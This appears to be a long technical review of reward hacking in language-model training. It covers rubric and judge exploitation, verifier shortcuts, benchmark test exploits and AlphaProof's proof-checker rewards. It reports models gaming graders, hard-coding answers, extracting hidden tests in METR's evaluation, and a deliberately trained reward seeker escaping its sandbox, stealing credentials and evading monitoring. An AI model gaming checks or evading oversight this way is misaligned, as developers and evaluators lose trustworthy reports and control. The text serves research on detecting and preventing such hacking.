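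Ensembles of reward models miss hacks that exploit shared errors, which arise because the models learned from the same comparisons and extrapolate in the same direction. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1, half from a cause common to all the models and half independent. Averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 0.505. Penalising disagreement between the models doesn't help with the shared half, because they don't disagree about it. If all five give a bad response a score of 6, the mean, the lowest score and the penalised score are all 6.

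Using several language models as judges did not prevent exploitation either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that training on the combined judgements of several models at first improved a policy's answers to school mathematics problems. With longer training, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The policy had evidently learned to exploit mistakes that the judges shared.

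Combining reward models in an ensemble makes the score more accurate, but there is no error-free result, like that of a finished game, to correct the errors that the models share.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric replaces the vague question of which answer is better with a list of specific ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used language models to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually with a reference answer as a guide. An LLM judge then decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is

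r = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and criteria about avoiding common errors 0.9. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The rubric could contain these criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Warns that the combination increases the risk of bleeding | 1.0 |
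| Recommends asking a doctor or pharmacist about other painkillers | 0.7 |
| Explains what warfarin does | 0.3 |
| Avoids telling the user to stop taking warfarin | 0.9 |

An answer that meets all four criteria except the explanation gets 2.6/2.9 = 0.90. One that leaves out only the warning about bleeding still gets 1.9/2.9 = 0.66, although it fails to answer the question. An answer that meets all four criteria but also makes several false statements about other drugs gets the full reward of 1.

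A program that checks a final answer is a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion and no need for judgement. Rubrics extend this approach to medicine and other fields where no program can check the whole answer. In their best version, Gunjal and colleagues gave the judge the rubric and asked for one overall rating, which avoids fixed weights for each criterion. Compared with training on a judge's direct rating from 1 to 10, this raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

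The smaller gain, on the multiple-choice test, is more convincing because that format leaves little room for exploiting a judge's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and on HealthBench, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes could have benefited from them on HealthBench too. Reference answers also explain much of the improvement. In a separate experiment on HealthBench, policies trained on direct ratings scored 23.9%, those trained on ratings from a judge that could see a reference answer scored 31.7%, and those trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9%.

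Rubrics can also supplement rewards from programs. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a project that used program checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination worked better than either alone.

### How policies exploit rubrics

A rubric score can mislead because the judge applies a criterion wrongly or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge, and had a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) check the results. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that a policy newly met according to its judge and calculated the share, by weight, that all three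 panel members rejected.

| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 83% medical, 76% science | 92% for both |
| New credits rejected by the panel, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits rejected by the panel, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score of the medical policy | Peaked at 0.293, then fell | Still rising at the end, at 0.316 |

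The 83% agreement rate was measured on responses from before training, but by the end of training, most of the new credit the medical policy gained from the weak judge was undeserved. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit to responses that met only one part of a two-part criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or were only roughly on topic.

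Using a strong judge did not solve the second problem. When given the rubric, the panel of models preferred the trained medical policy's responses to the original's on 85.8% of prompts. Without a rubric, the same models preferred the original's responses on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's responses scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for accuracy and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

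This probably happens because listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing everything it should avoid. In these rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on correctness or leaving something out. The trained policy wrote longer responses with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational and that their panel consists of models, which may share the judges' faults. They also trained only one policy for each combination of settings.

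Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to choose when to stop training without consulting a panel. They show the policy the rubric, let it write responses, and measure how likely the same policy would be to write them without the rubric. This probability rises as the policy learns to follow rubrics unaided. In every run, it peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the weak judge's reward kept rising almost to the end. But the probability tracks the panel's rubric scores, so it would not reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

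Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known faults in a judge to see how a policy finds them. The judge added a bonus of 0.5 for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words, a certain format or praise for the response itself. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to produce the feature, and the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The hack became established within 68 to 478 training steps, and sooner if the feature already tended to appear in good answers.

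The damage from a planted fault could exceed the benefit of training. A policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training on medical questions, 47.4 after training without a planted fault, and 36.1 after training with a planted bonus of 0.5 for self-praise. That bonus is large, however, and faults in ordinary judges may be less consistent and harder to find.

Two further methods try to make rubrics more robust. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the judge uses a different random selection of criteria at each training step, so a policy can't rely as easily on a simple template. However, an answer that gets undeserved credit for every criterion still gets full marks whichever criteria are selected. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to find and fix faults in rubrics before training.

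Like the rules of a game, a rubric is explicit and fixed in advance, and it gives a bounded score. But a person has to decide what to leave out of the criteria, and a model has to interpret them.

### Training judges on known hacks

A judge can be exploited even when it only has to compare each response with a reference answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with such a judge. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them.

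Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such empty responses on other judges. The table gives the average share of these responses that the judges accepted on one set of questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Empty responses accepted |
|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in the failed run | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% |

GPT-o1, which had learned to reason at length before answering, did much better than GPT-4o here, although on another set of questions it accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time. Neither asking ordinary judges to reason step by step nor taking a majority vote was a reliable defence, and both sometimes made the problem worse. Newer judges may resist these particular strings, but a judge that is rarely fooled on average can still be exploited if training finds the few strings that work.

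To fix the fault, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions written by a language model, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these sentences wrong. They added the sentences to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained new judges with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. On most question sets, the new judges accepted almost none of the ten empty responses, even though the training data did not contain them. The smaller judge's verdicts on ordinary answers also closely matched people's verdicts.

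This is a good result against known attacks, but a policy trained against the new judges might find other weaknesses. The new attacks on improved versions of KataGo suggest this, as does Karpathy's account of adding bad strings to a reward model's training data.

Repeated rounds of attack and repair would imitate the way an opponent in self-play exposes mistakes. The attacker's role is easy to automate, since training any policy to maximise the judge's score is also a search for the judge's errors. Labelling the attacks is harder. Zhao and colleagues could label their fragments automatically because the first sentence of a solution is almost never a complete answer. If a policy learns to give a subtly false medical explanation, someone has to recognise that it is false before the judge can learn from it. In Go, by contrast, the rules determine the correct label as soon as an attacker beats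 KataGo.

### Debate with a fallible judge

*Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to make hidden errors easier to recognise by rewarding an opponent for pointing them out. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a judge chooses the winner. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser −1, so the average reward stays at 0, as in self-play. A judge who could not have found a mistake alone may understand it once the opponent explains it.

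Suppose a debater earns 1 for winning and −1 for losing, and makes a false claim that would usually persuade the judge if nobody challenged it. The opponent challenges it correctly. If the judge sides with the challenger 90% of the time, the false claim earns an average of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and training makes it rarer. If the challenge is too technical and the judge accepts it only 30% of the time, the claim earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and training makes it more common. Competition therefore helps only if the judge is good at recognising a correct challenge.

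Competition between debaters can't remove a judge's bias if it affects the verdict whatever the opponent says. If the judge favours the more confident speaker, both debaters learn to sound confident, and neither gains by admitting doubt. Unlike in RLHF, this doesn't raise the average reward, so developers wouldn't see the usual sign of overoptimisation, a growing gap between a rising reward and quality. They would have to test the judge on questions with known answers to find out whether debates still lead to the truth.

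Like self-play, debate trains a model against an opponent for a zero-sum reward, but a human or learned judge decides who wins. If the debaters train against a fixed judge for long enough, they may find arguments that win regardless of the truth.

### How far optimisation can go

Claims that a method eliminates overoptimisation apply only to the amount of optimisation tested. The best ensemble results cover 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, or 12,500 responses per prompt in best-of-n sampling, and response quality could still decline beyond those limits. AlphaZero, which was rewarded for game outcomes, did not need early stopping to avoid such a decline.

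Repeated relabelling is the only one of these methods with a formula that predicts unlimited improvement, and in the four-round experiment its gains became small after the third round. The evidence therefore suggests that these methods let useful optimisation continue for longer, in some cases much longer, but does not show that it can continue indefinitely. Developers who use them still need a measure of quality that the policy is not trained to maximise, and have to stop optimising when that measure begins to fall.

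## Answer checkers and software tests as rewards

A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem about as fast as it can score a finished game. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), this program is called the verifier, and the reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise. For a mathematics problem, the verifier extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a stored one. For a programming exercise, it runs the submitted code on a set of tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, traces the term RLVR to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1.

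### DeepSeek-R1's choice of reward

The Chinese company DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero to reason by reinforcement learning alone. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known one, or whether the code passed its tests. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning between designated tags. Neither part depended on whether the reasoning was sound.

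DeepSeek decided against using neural reward models to score final answers or individual steps in reasoning tasks, because it had observed that policies hack such models during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process.

For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 responses. The training method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), compares each response with the rest of its group:

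advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If 4 of the 16 responses pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing response has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one has −0.58, so training makes passing responses more likely and failing ones less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so the policy learns nothing from the question.

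Training lasted 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, and programs scored about 5.3 million responses. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each question. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are well above the human competitors' average.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, for which it had no verifier. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. It also trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared.

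DeepSeek used these reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The contrast with R1-Zero's 10,400 steps fits Karpathy's account of why developers stop early, but the comparison is not controlled, since the tasks differed as well as the rewards.

### A shortcut that passes the tests

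A program can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs, because tests cover only a limited number of them. The reward, like the score in CoastRunners, is then an exact measurement of a proxy.

Suppose a policy solves a task properly in 1% of attempts, passes the tests by a shortcut in 10%, and fails in 89%. Training it to imitate only the attempts that passed would remove the failures and keep the ratio of the other two, leaving about 9% proper solutions (1/11) and 91% shortcuts (10/11). Proper solutions would be about nine times as common as before, but a user who receives a passing program would still usually get a shortcut.

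The policy gradient described at the start does not keep the ratio. It changes each internal score in proportion to the response's probability, so the first push for the shortcut is 0.10 × 0.89 = 0.089, while the push for the proper solution is only 0.0089. If the policy has one internal score for each of the three outcomes and training takes small steps, the example develops as follows:

| Average reward | Proper solutions | Shortcuts | Failures |
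|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (start) | 1.0% | 10% | 89% |
| 0.50 | 1.8% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.93 | 1.0% | 92% | 7% |
| 0.99 | 0.4% | 98.6% | 1% |

The reward rises all the way, while proper solutions first become more common and then almost disappear.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the general condition for this. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then p(1 − q), assuming the verifier never rejects a correct one. It falls while the reward rises if

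p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

The left side is the loss as accepted responses shift from correct to wrong, and the right side is the gain from having more responses accepted. In the three-outcome example, q rises whenever shortcuts make up more than half of accepted responses. In a neural network, an update that favours correct responses can also make shortcuts more likely, so a smaller share may be enough. In a small simulated task, correctness and reward both rose when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start. At 30%, correctness rose and later fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

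Moya and colleagues also tested a language model with 500 million parameters. The model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint in which only the last two digits were right. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% copies of the hint and 40% responses that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

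In the three-outcome example, an even start would have stayed even. Copying a hint works the same way for every prompt, which may have made it easier to reinforce than the real task. The experiment shows how far a shortcut can spread under ordinary training, but the researchers built the fault into the verifier and taught the model the shortcut beforehand.

### Shortcuts in a logic task

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, looked for a shortcut that they had not taught. Each of their 1,000 tasks lists trains with their cars and directions, and asks for a rule that explains which trains go east. Suppose one train has a red car and goes east, while another has a blue car and goes west. One rule that explains this is "Trains with a red car go east." An answer that just names the first train as eastbound also sorts both trains correctly, so a verifier that checks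 only the sorting accepts it.

Helff and colleagues looked for such answers by renaming all the trains and cars and checking the same answer again. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut, because a real rule still works after the renaming and a list of names does not.

| Model | Hardest 250 tasks solved with a real rule | Shortcuts in all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
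| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral-3 models | 1–7% | 0 |

Shortcuts were most common on hard tasks. GPT-5 nano used them on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks. Some answers were lists disguised as rules, with the names written into the conditions.

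Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR, but the table supports this less firmly than they state it. They only presume that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models with RLVR, and two OLMo-3 models that certainly had RLVR training took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more RLVR training than OLMo-3, took only 13.

Their controlled experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the original verifier and one with the verifier that renames the trains. With the original verifier, the reward and the score on renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score on renamed tasks levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a maximum reward of 10. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. The faulty verifier therefore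 caused the shortcuts in this model, although real performance did not fall.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

A verifier can make many mistakes without giving the policy anything to exploit. Suppose it accepts a wrong response with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b, whatever the response contains. Correct responses then earn 1 − b on average and wrong ones earn a, so the average advantage of being correct is

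J = 1 − a − b.

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, J is 0.7. Correct responses still earn more on average, so the policy learns to produce them, but from a weaker signal. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness, and below 0 training favours wrong responses.

This calculation fails if the policy can trigger the error. Suppose the verifier accepts every response that contains a certain word, and 1% of wrong responses happen to contain it. Its measured false positive rate is 1%, and J is 0.99, so it looks almost perfect. But every wrong response with the word earns a reward of 1, so as the policy learns to use the word, the false positive rate can rise from 1% to 100%.

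Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a policy learned to exploit a flaw in the verifier. The task was arithmetic, and the verifier accepted any response that contained the word "python". The policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training with an accurate verifier. When a trigger of this kind worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it.

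Random errors did much less damage to the model Qwen2.5-7B in an experiment by Lv and colleagues. With the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, it still scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Training settings may explain part of the difference, since restoring a common limit on the size of updates recovered about 6 points in a short test.

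Studies also disagree about which kind of random error is worse. Rad and colleagues, training on programming tasks with J fixed at 0.3, got a final score of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Training without errors gave 20.8. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found false negatives more damaging on school mathematics problems. The two experiments used different tasks, and the gap between 16.0 and 14.6 is small.

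Repeatable false positives do not always lead to hacking. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied natural faults in the tests of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other tasks by only 0.20, and that the false positives did not spread over 800 steps. The policy apparently never learned to exploit the faults.

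Earlier training can make it easier for a model to find a shortcut to reward. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned six models on worked solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance then collapsed. Two of eight models without this fine-tuning also learned to hack, but their real performance stopped improving rather than collapsing.

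Benchmark scores can rise even when the reward is unsound. Gupta and Joshi report that training on random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the cause, and one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the test problems. This matters for the whole field because 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in the survey used a Qwen model.

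### Verifiers compared with an exact score

Most of these experiments measure real performance with another imperfect test. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a task where a program can compute the true score exactly. Each example shows a request with ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's authorisation level, and fixed rules that allow or block it. The policy must explain the decision by naming the features responsible. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so a program can find every smallest set of features that settles a decision.

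The true score combines *precision*, the share of the named features that matter, with *recall*, the share of the deciding features that the explanation names:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. Suppose three features settle a decision. An explanation that names exactly those three scores 1. One that names them and five others has a recall of 1 and a precision of 3/8, so it scores 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the named features are sufficient to settle the decision gives both explanations full marks.

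Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the exact score and with several degraded verifiers. The model's true score was 0.731 before this training. Where the table gives two figures, each comes from a separate run.

| Verifier used in training | Final true score |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Language model that identifies the named features | 0.865 |
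| Exact score with one access rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Only checks the decision | 0.714 |
| Only checks recall | 0.692 |
| Only checks that the named features are sufficient | 0.667 and 0.639 |

In the first run with the sufficiency verifier, the verifier's score reached 0.940 on test examples while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to name more features. The verifier that checked only the decision failed because nearly every response stated the right decision. All rewards were therefore equal on 137 of the 150 steps, and equal rewards give no training signal under the GRPO formula.

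Random errors at a rate of 15% left the policy worse than before training. This seems to conflict with the experiments that tolerated 40%, but an explanation here involves ten features. The chance that at least one is misread is 1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 80%, so most rewards were wrong by some amount. A developer would see that something was wrong with the noisy verifier, because it reported scores about 0.15 below the true ones, but not with the sufficiency verifier, which reported near-perfect results.

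Using the language model as a judge did no measurable harm. Before training, it rated the worse of two explanations higher only 9% of the time, and on average its scores were slightly too low. But this was a single run of 150 steps on a narrow task, so it is weak evidence against the failures of LLM judges described earlier.

In ten additional runs with different software and two models, the sufficiency verifier did harm every time, by more than two standard errors in seven runs. The loss relative to training on the exact score was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain the difference. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

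### Audits of benchmarks

Developers often train on tasks like those in public benchmarks, so audits of benchmarks indicate how common exploitable tests are. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Rajan of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models have to fix real faults in open-source software. With repeated attempts, an attacker found a wrong fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and a single attempt was enough on 18.4%. For R2E-Gym, another collection of software tasks, the figure was at least 25%. These percentages do not show how often a model would exploit such tests during training.

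Test suites with too few tests also inflate scores when nobody is trying to cheat. HumanEval is an older set of short programming problems. When researchers gave it 80 times as many tests, models' measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%.

Answer checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one audit, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct answers that researchers had rewritten in an equivalent form, such as 0.5 for 1/2. In another audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. These errors leave correct answers unrewarded but rarely give a policy a way to exploit the reward. One exception is a checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

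An agent with computer access can also look for the tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that modern agents often write expected answers directly into their code or attack the tests, sometimes despite instructions not to.

Cheating can have a very large effect on measurements of a model's ability. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person would take on software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one case the model used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that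 revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the longest tasks, and counting them as failures may understate the model's abilities, since it might have been able to solve the tasks it cheated on. METR judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The last row of the table is roughly what training would reward if developers used such tasks without detecting the cheating.

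### Effects beyond the flawed tasks

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested what happens when training rewards cheating on a large scale. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew were hackable. They think an ordinary training run could plausibly look like this if the developer made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

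The model learned to hack these environments and also misbehaved in tests outside them. In simulated cybersecurity evaluations, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials, and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. One simulation was based on a real incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model would also tamper with its own reward, evade monitoring so it could cheat, and give dangerous biological advice if a grader would reward it.

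The model still appeared aligned in evaluations that lacked a clear grader or a harmful action that would earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task. Ordinary alignment tests therefore gave little warning of the harmful behaviour. When the model did take harmful actions, its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader.

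The starting version of the model never carried out an unauthorised attack in these simulations, so something in the further training changed its behaviour. Reward hacking is the obvious candidate, but a comparison with the starting version alone can't separate the effect of hackable environments from that of more reinforcement learning in general. The researchers had also deliberately chosen flawed environments. They tentatively conclude that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor for recent incidents.

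### Hidden tests, better verifiers and audits

Hidden tests are the simplest fix. They usually expose a program that hard-codes answers to the tests the policy can read. A wrong program that fails on 5% of inputs passes 20 random hidden tests with probability 0.95²⁰ = 36%, and 100 tests with probability 0.6%. But a program that fails on one input in 10,000 passes 100 tests 99% of the time. If the hidden tests determine the reward, training favours programs whose faults the tests don't detect, even if the policy never sees the tests. Developers therefore need some tests that they use only for measurement. METR's experience shows that an agent may also find out what the hidden tests contain.

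Developers can look for faults in a verifier before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes *fuzzing* the verifier, which means feeding it many unusual inputs to see what it wrongly accepts. The method targets defects such as running only the visible tests or taking printed text as proof that a program works. In the MBPP study, fixing just the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives. Using a language model to write the new tests is less reliable, since 61.9% of such tests in Rajan's audit rejected the correct fix.

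Blocking access to the verifier addresses a different weakness. Gupta and Joshi report that, in one set of agent tasks, stricter controls on the grading environment reduced the rate of successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing real success. They tested finished models, so the result doesn't show whether further training would lead to new exploits.

Some developers add a reward model or an LLM judge to check that a response does what the instructions intended. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that this takes extra memory and computation during training. Adding such a check also brings back the kind of learned reward that DeepSeek wanted to avoid.

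No analysis of the training record can replace an independent check of correctness. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases. Suppose every accepted response is correct in one case and a third of them are wrong in the other. If the verifier returns the same rewards in both, the responses and updates are also the same, so nothing in the record distinguishes the cases.

Their own repair audits accepted responses to check whether they are really correct. It lowers the probability of responses that fail an audit and adjusts the update so that the overall acceptance rate keeps rising as before. This shifts probability from wrong accepted responses to correct ones. In the digit task, ordinary training ended with 2.2% correct responses. Auditing every accepted response gave 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them gave 95.2%.

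Other results suggest that checks sometimes have to be frequent. In the arithmetic experiment with trigger words, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with an accurate one at regular intervals. Using the accurate verifier on every tenth step was enough to keep runs improving that would otherwise have stalled. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. In both experiments, a program could do the audits because it could compute the right answer. Auditing ordinary software means running more thorough tests or having a programmer read the code, and either can miss a fault.

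## Proof checkers as rewards in mathematics

Tests can check a program on only a limited number of inputs, but a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases. A *proof assistant* is software for writing proofs in a formal language, so that a computer can check every step. Developers increasingly train models to write proofs in a proof assistant called Lean, and they can use the result of Lean's check as the reward.

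### Proving as a one-player game

At any point in a Lean proof, the state consists of the remaining goals and the facts available for proving them. A move is a *tactic*, a short command that changes the goals. Suppose the goal is "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true". One tactic assumes that P and Q are true, which leaves the goal "Q and P". A second splits this into two goals, Q and P. Each follows from the assumption, so one more tactic per goal completes the proof.

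The tactics build a *proof term*, a data structure that contains the whole argument. Lean's *kernel*, a small program, then checks the proof term, so a tactic can be complicated or even faulty without making the result unreliable.

In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learns to find Lean proofs much as AlphaZero learned to win games. They compare proving to a single-player game. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. When a goal splits, only the longest branch counts, so the four-tactic proof above scores −3. This rule encourages AlphaProof to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. If two parts need ten tactics in total, they add −5 to the score when split evenly and −8 when split into two and eight.

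A completed Lean proof has several of the properties that make a game's outcome hard to exploit. If the aim is to prove the formal statement, a valid proof achieves that aim rather than a proxy for it. Lean's kernel, which checks the proof, is as reliable for a bizarre proof as for an ordinary one, and a computer can run the check millions of times.

The boundary is less secure than in Go, where a program chooses from a list of legal moves. A Lean tactic is a string of text that runs code, and a submitted file can contain more than a proof. AlphaProof's developers therefore run every finished proof through a separate copy of Lean and confirm that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

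Failed proof attempts also give less information than lost games. Every game of Go ends with a result, but a proof search that runs out of time doesn't show that the statement is false. AlphaProof learns only from completed proofs and disproofs.

Training with a proof checker differs from self-play mainly in that there is no opponent. In self-play, the opponent exploits unsound moves and improves along with the player. The proof checker's kernel rejects invalid steps, even those any opponent would have missed, but it can't supply harder problems as the policy improves.

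### AlphaProof's supply of problems

A chess program can generate its training positions through self-play from the starting position, but AlphaProof needed a large collection of statements to prove, and people had written far too few in Lean. Hubert and colleagues therefore trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, a task called *autoformalisation*.

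Experts first translated about 2,500 problems into formal statements by hand. The model was then trained on problems with known translations, and AlphaProof tried to prove the model's translations equivalent to the experts'. Those it proved equivalent were added to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples. In total, the model turned about 1 million problems into 80 million formal statements.

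AlphaProof's final translator correctly translated 60% of 50 representative Olympiad problems on its first attempt, but only 33% of those in combinatorics. These errors did little harm in training, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement, and a valid proof of it was still valid mathematics. By contrast, rewarding a wrong program that passes its tests teaches a policy a bad habit.

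A matchmaker program chose statements and randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove each one. It favoured new statements and those that AlphaProof had solved in only some recent attempts, over those it always proved or never solved. It also allowed more search after failures. This kept the problems near AlphaProof's current level, as an equal opponent does in self-play. Unlike an opponent, a fixed collection runs out of suitable problems, and the share of statements that AlphaProof had neither proved nor disproved fell steadily during training.

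For especially hard problems, Gemini generated hundreds of thousands of variants of each target problem, including simpler versions, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then trained on these variants together with the target, a method that Hubert and colleagues call *test-time reinforcement learning*. A badly chosen variant wastes computing time but can't lead to a reward for an invalid proof, because the kernel still checks every proof.

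### Search and learning

AlphaZero began with random weights, but random text would almost never form a useful tactic. AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network therefore trained first on code and mathematical writing, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean. It proposes tactics and estimates how many more a proof will need.

The search resembles AlphaZero's. To compare tactics, it converts the estimated number of remaining steps, T, into a score:

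Q = γ^(T − 1),

where γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.9 (an invented value), a line that needs four more tactics scores 0.73 and one that needs eight scores 0.48, so the search favours the first.

When a goal has split into parts that all need proofs, the search uses 1 − Q instead. The four-step part then scores 0.27 and the eight-step part 0.52. The search therefore favours the harder part, which makes sense because work on the easy part is wasted if the hard part cannot be proved.

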